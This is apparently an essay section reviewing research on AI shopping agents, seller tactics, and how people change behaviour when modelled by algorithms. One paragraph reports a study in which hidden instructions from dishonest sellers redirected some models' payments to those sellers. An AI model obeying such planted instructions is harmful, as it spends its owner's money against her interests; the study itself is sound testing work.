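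A favorite that many agents share has a similar effect. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two models picked it about 25% of the time, and some staplers never sold. This concentration isn't irrational in itself, because the agents knew nothing about the buyer, and a perfectly consistent agent in that position would choose the same watch every time. But if real buyers also say little about themselves, their agents would all err in the same direction, as in the case where every error favored the red kettle.

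### How sellers adapt

If agents respond mainly to price and quality, sellers have to compete on those, and the market becomes more like the model. But sellers will also exploit anything else that makes an agent buy. Allouah and colleagues estimate that, with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row of a site's listings to the top would let a seller about double the price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise the price by only 17%. An "Overall Pick" label from the site allowed price increases of 65% to 138%. The site's owner controls both placement and labels, so it could gain considerable power over what agents buy.

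A "Sponsored" label made the agents slightly less likely to buy a product when its position stayed the same. Advertising might still pay if it moved the product to a better position.

Sellers can also rewrite their descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI system revise one product's description, using data on what the buying agents had chosen, and told it not to invent features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the revisions had no significant effect, but one phone cover gained 23.6 points. Some of the new descriptions may simply have been more informative, which could benefit buyers. Researchers could test this by asking people to compare the products before and after reading the revisions.

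Bansal and colleagues also tested dishonest sales tactics, including fake awards, invented customer reviews, warnings about competitors, and hidden instructions to choose a particular business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and some smaller models, hidden instructions often redirected all payments to the dishonest seller. When agents take the first offer they receive, a business gains more from replying quickly than from improving its food.

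A product that agents favor may become harder to displace, because agents prefer products with more reviews. According to the equation for GPT-4.1, doubling a product's reviews lets its seller charge 37% more without losing sales. If agents buy the favored product more often and their owners leave reviews at the usual rate, it collects more reviews, which lead to more purchases. This resembles the feedback loop in recommender systems, but it doesn't require retraining a model.

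Sellers' agents can also charge different people different prices. Xie cites a field experiment by Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra in which personalized prices were expected to increase a firm's profit by 19% compared with the best single price. They reduced customers' total benefit by 23%, even though more than 60% of customers would have paid less. With personalized prices, the market no longer has the single price of the kettle example. A buyer's agent might resist by hiding information about her, but then the seller's agent is more likely to misjudge what she will pay, and the sale may fail.

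But Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which agents' mistakes can leave buyers better off. Sellers lower their prices because the agents' choices don't match people's preferences, and buyers can gain more from the lower prices than they lose from the mistakes.

### Accepting the purchase

In Project Deal, one man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had predicted his taste very well but had no information about what he owned. He would probably have refused the deal if the agent had asked him first.

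Asking takes time, which people hope to save by delegating. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that demand for agents will depend on how people trade off good decisions against less effort. Someone who keeps a kettle that cost $2 too much because returning it would take an hour may be acting rationally, but the purchase is still a poor guide to which kettle she would have chosen.

This matters if the next agent learns from her purchases. An agent that learned from the grocery app's orders of cheap pasta would wrongly infer that the shopper was thrifty. The agents in Ellis and Huang's experiment learned from choices people had made themselves. To give later agents the same kind of data, developers would have to keep an owner's own choices separate from those her agents made, and occasionally ask her to choose without help.

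### Agents as textbook maximizers

Hadfield and Koh advise economists against keeping their existing models and just replacing the word "consumer" with "agent", partly because some research has questioned whether language models have stable preferences at all. They add that small differences between agents and people can grow when many agents interact, and that nobody can be sure what a trained system is optimizing. They understand why economists might want to reuse the models, since developers build AI systems to optimize something, the training text includes economics textbooks, and several experiments have found that language models' choices are consistent with expected utility.

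Some of their evidence is out of date. They cite a finding that the best model of 2024 did only 33% better than guessing on tests of economic reasoning, but Ge and colleagues have since found that reasoning models come close to maximizing expected payoff in simple gambles. Their last objection still applies, because an agent that reasons well can still maximize the wrong thing.

Even agents that pursue the right goal can move a market away from the competitive model. Hadfield and Koh review simulations in which sellers' pricing algorithms, each trained separately to raise its own firm's profit, settled on prices above the competitive level without any agreement between the firms. One explanation is that the algorithms stop trying new prices before they reach a lower one that would earn more. Studies have also found evidence of such an effect in the German gasoline market, where sellers began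 using pricing algorithms in 2017. If the five shops used algorithms like these, the kettle might cost $38 at every shop, and an agent that checked them all would save its owner nothing.

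## How people adapt to being modelled

A buying agent can bring a market closer to its textbook model without changing the person it buys for. But people can also react to models, in two opposite ways. They may adopt a model's way of choosing, which makes the model describe them better, or they may act to influence what a system concludes about them, which makes their behavior a worse guide to what they want.

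The best-known research on people adopting a model is about economics students and doesn't involve AI. These students spend years studying a model in which everyone is self-interested.

### Does studying economics make people selfish?

Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, had students play a *prisoner's dilemma* for real money. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $3 and the other player gets nothing. Each player then earns a dollar more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players will both defect and get $1 each instead of the $2 they would have got by cooperating.

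The students met in groups of three, talked for a while and then made their choices in separate rooms. The researchers added a random amount to each student's pay so that nobody could work out how the others had played.

| Situation | Economics majors who defected | Other students who defected |
|---|---|---|
| All 267 games | 60.4% | 38.8% |
| Games without promises | 71.8% | 47.3% |
| Games in which players could promise to cooperate | 28.6% | 25.9% |
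| Separate survey: the partner is certain to cooperate | 58% | 34% |

The economics majors behaved more like the model, although they still cooperated about 40% of the time. Men defected more often than women, but after Frank and colleagues adjusted for sex, year of study and the rules of the game, economics majors were still about 17 percentage points more likely to defect. The difference nearly vanished when players could make promises, even though nobody could enforce them.

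As with the economists in Marwell and Ames's experiment, the difference may only reflect who chooses to study economics. In the games without promises, economics majors defected about equally often early and late in their degrees, while other students defected less in their last two years than in their first two. Studying economics may therefore have kept students from becoming more cooperative in the way that other students did. But the comparison is weak because the younger and older students were different people.

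Frank and colleagues also followed some students through one semester, asking them in September and December whether they would report a billing error in their favor and whether they would return a lost envelope containing $100. Answers became more cynical in a class of 48 whose teacher emphasized the prisoner's dilemma, but not in a class of 115 whose teacher specialized in the economy of Maoist China. In an astronomy class, answers became slightly less cynical. This is better evidence for an effect of teaching, but it rests on hypothetical questions and one teacher of each kind. Frank and colleagues say their evidence for the difference is stronger than their evidence for its cause.

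Later studies mostly point to selection. Frey and Meier (2003) tracked individual students' real donations over time. Business students were more selfish than average because more selfish people chose the subject, not because of what they learned. Other economics students were no more selfish than the average student. The psychologist Adam Grant cites a study of over 28,000 Swiss students in which 62% of economics students had given at least once to a fund for students in need, compared with 69% of the rest. Economics students were already less likely to give before their first lecture, at 71% compared with 75%.

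*Does Economics Make you Selfish?*, a more recent study by Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2019), measured students' preferences and their expectations of others before and after a semester of microeconomics. It compared four intermediate microeconomics courses at the University of Massachusetts Amherst with a large nutrition course (Girardi, *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*). Economics had no significant effect on students' preferences or policy views. However, because the courses were intermediate, most of the students had presumably met the self-interested model before, and the study would have missed any effect of first learning it.

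Researchers also dispute whether games and surveys reveal how economists behave. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, accept that economics students seem less cooperative in both, but urge readers to watch what economists do instead. The survey of 576 professors by Frank and colleagues partly supports each side. The share of economists who gave nothing to charity was more than double that in any other field. But economists as a group gave 91% of what their estimated incomes would predict, and reported slightly more volunteer work than average.

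Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1996) replied in *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?* that training in economics encourages the view that people are mainly self-interested, that people who hold this view expect others to defect, and that people who expect defection nearly always defect themselves. Training could therefore increase defection without changing what people want. But this can't fully explain why economics majors defect more, because they were also more willing to defect on a partner who was certain to cooperate. That greater willingness could easily be a selection effect.

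### The name of the game

If expectations matter this much, even a game's name might change how people play it. In *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004), American students and Israeli pilots played repeated prisoner's dilemmas called either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game". The rules and payoffs were the same under both names.

The game's name affected cooperation much more than people who knew the players had expected, and the players' reputations did not predict who would cooperate. In a review of such experiments, Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2023) report that cooperation among 48 players over seven rounds was 34.6 percentage points higher when the game was called the Community Game. Changing the name was apparently enough to move people a long way towards or away from the self-interested model.

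The review in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* also shows that the effect is less reliable than this suggests. A later experiment with 448 people found a difference of 18.5 points, but several others found no significant effect, and a few found a slight difference in the opposite direction. In Bernold and colleagues' own experiment with 188 people in Zurich, players contributed more to a common pool under the Community label when they played repeatedly, but not when they decided only once.

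The larger experiment, by Ellingsen and others, also tested whether the label changes preferences or expectations. The label made a difference when both players chose at the same time and had to guess what the other would do, but it had no effect when one player chose first and the other could see the choice. This suggests that the label changed expectations, because if the word "community" had made people care more about cooperating, it should have worked in both versions.

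*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) found the opposite result but supports the same explanation. People contributed more when the game had the Wall Street name, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for players' expectations. Labels seem to affect players by changing what they expect others to do, and different groups can read the same label differently. A chatbot that described a disagreement between flatmates as a negotiation might affect them similarly, but nobody in these experiments played with or consulted an AI.

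### Learning an AI's bias

People can also pick up an AI's way of judging without having it explained to them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people saw groups of twelve faces for half a second each and said whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

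Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. It exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. The best way to predict a coin that lands heads 53% of the time is to guess heads every time. Similarly, a network trained on random answers with the same slight bias classified every group as more sad. Another network, trained on nearly correct answers with a 3-point bias, reproduced a bias of exactly 3 points.

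Another 50 people judged 300 groups of faces. They saw the network's answer after giving their own, and could then change their minds. Their initial answers were "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they worked with the network and 56.3% while they worked with it. By the last of six blocks the rate was 61.4%, which closed about three quarters of the gap between their original rate and the network's. The network was a model of human judgment that overstated a human bias, and people's judgments moved towards it, which is Barnesian performativity in behavior.

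The participants could not have copied the network's answers, because they gave their own first. But they may not have learned its way of reading faces, since a habit of saying "sad" when in doubt would produce the same figures. The stated source also mattered. When Glickman and Sharot told people that the network's answers came from another person, the share of "sad" answers in the last block was only 55.3%.

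In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. After working with an algorithm that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. After working with one that overstated the figure by about 25 points, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. The two algorithms had equally large effects relative to people's starting points, but participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

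The same thing happened with a commercial product, the image generator Stable Diffusion, which produced white men 85% of the time when asked for pictures of a financial manager. Participants asked to pick the most likely financial manager from six faces chose a white man 32% of the time before seeing such pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. A group that looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

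Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the effects last. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports an experiment that did. Half of its 199 volunteers sorted cases first with help from a biased AI and then without it. They kept making the AI's errors after the help stopped, which copying can't explain.

Professional Go players have had years to learn from programs that play better than any human. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, used such a program to judge 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, players made better moves and more often made moves that nobody had made before.

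A Go player's new move may be copied from a program, since players can memorize its openings. Positions later in a game rarely repeat, so improvement there would be better evidence that players had learned how to choose moves. A Go program also sets a standard of good play rather than describing how people play. The rational chooser in economics textbooks is a similar standard, but Go players can see who won, whereas someone choosing a pension or a partner may never find out whether they chose well.

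### Clicking with the algorithm in mind

People who know that a system is learning from them have a reason to behave differently while it does. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, contrast two kinds of user. A *naive* user reacts to each item in whatever way she enjoys most at the time. A *strategic* user chooses her reactions to maximize the expected total over all T items she will see:

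E[U₁ + U₂ + … + U_T]

Here U₁ is her utility from the first item, U₂ her utility from the second, and so on. Suppose a cat video is worth 1 unit to her, but she believes that clicking on it will fill her next ten recommendations with cat videos worth only 0.2 each. If she skips it, she expects ten varied recommendations worth 0.5 each. Clicking gives her 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3, and skipping gives her 10 × 0.5 = 5. So she skips a video she would have liked, and the app may classify her as disliking cats.

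To test whether people do this, Cen and colleagues built a music player, recruited 750 people and analyzed data from 657 of them. They told a random half that the software would recommend songs to them at the end, and the other half that it was learning what people in general like. Before the second of two five-minute sessions, they also told some participants that the software would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. In fact, everyone heard songs picked at random.

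Participants told about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, those told about listening time rated 6.4, and those told about neither were in between. The instructions about listening time didn't mention ratings, so participants who received them weren't simply following instructions when they rated fewer songs. They seem to have already assumed that music services learn from likes, and to have made less effort to rate songs when they thought this one didn't.

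The promise of personal recommendations also changed behavior. People who expected them gave 3.6 more ratings, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song. They apparently sacrificed some listening to give the software more information about their tastes. Participants over 35 also gave more ratings when they expected recommendations.

In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described doing something similar on real platforms. That figure is rough because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers, and its counts varied widely across ten attempts. One participant hated a song by the punk band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed, used private browsing, or kept several accounts so that a link from a friend wouldn't affect their recommendations.

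Strategic clicking is counterperformative because when recommenders treat clicks as evidence of what people like, they give people a reason to click differently, which makes clicks weaker evidence. Suppose a user likes half the videos an app shows her. If her clicks had no consequences, she would click on 80% of the videos she likes and 10% of the others, so there would be an 89% chance that she likes a video she clicks on. Once she knows that the app is learning from her clicks, she skips half of the videos she likes and would have clicked on, to avoid getting too many like them, and clicks on 20% of the others to steer the app towards new subjects. The chance that she likes a video she clicks on falls to 67%, although her tastes haven't changed.

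Retraining on the new clicks doesn't solve this, because the developers still can't tell which clicks she meant as instructions. They may also misread a trial of a new recommender. Cen and colleagues point out that if users click "like" more often under the new version, they may be enjoying it more, or they may be trying to correct suggestions they dislike.

The experiment shows that people's behavior depends on what they believe about an algorithm, but it doesn't measure how much information is lost. Some strategic behavior could even provide more information. A listener who honestly rates twice as many songs reveals more about her taste than one who lets them play. Even the thumbs-up for the Blink-182 song was an accurate request for more punk, though it was misleading as a rating of that song. Software that treated ratings as requests would model her taste more accurately.

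The strategic user weighs the future consequences of each click and gives up a small pleasure now for better recommendations later. This can make her less like the user the recommender's designers assumed and more like the forward-looking planner of economic theory. Cen and colleagues did not test whether strategic users ended up with songs they liked better, so their study does not show whether such users plan well.

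Agents that learn from their owners' choices create the same incentive. A shopper who wants her agent to be thrifty might buy cheap pasta herself for a few weeks to train it, even though she prefers a mid-priced one.

### Teaching an AI to be fair

People also change their behavior to influence how an AI will treat others. The evidence comes from the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the split is rejected, neither gets anything. A strictly self-interested person would accept a single cent, but most people refuse very unequal offers. Frank and colleagues describe an experiment by John Carter and Michael Irons in which the lowest offer that economics majors would accept averaged $1.70 out of $10, compared with $2.44 for other students. The economics majors were again closer to the model.

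Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found that people change their behavior when they know it will train an AI. In five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each, participants decided whether to accept offers from other people or from an AI. Some knew that their decisions would train an AI to make offers. According to WashU, the researchers' university, the payouts were only $1 to $6, and these participants were consistently more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money.

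Treiman and colleagues found that people training an AI rejected more unfair offers whether or not they stood to benefit from the training. They kept doing so after the researchers told them that their decisions would no longer train anything. Long-term self-interest could explain the rejections by people who would face the trained AI later, since they gain by teaching it to be generous, just as a strategic listener gains by rating songs. It would not explain the rejections by people who had nothing to gain from the training, or those made after the training ended.

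Treiman and colleagues interpret the persistence as a habit, but the task might instead have made people care more about fairness. Researchers could test this by giving the same people a different decision, such as how to divide $10 between themselves and a stranger. A habit of pressing "reject" would not affect that choice, while a stronger concern for fairness should lead them to give more.

*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* describes earlier experiments in which people became less willing to punish an unfair person after dealing with an unfair algorithm. Those experiments included no fair algorithm, so dealing with any algorithm, fair or unfair, might have had the same effect.

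This persistence also makes it harder to say whether the training data are wrong. Developers who want to know how people normally respond to unfair offers will get distorted data from people who know they are training an AI. But if the new behavior lasts, the data will describe those people fairly well from then on. The data will still be wrong about people who never trained an AI, who are likely to be most of the people the AI later interacts with.
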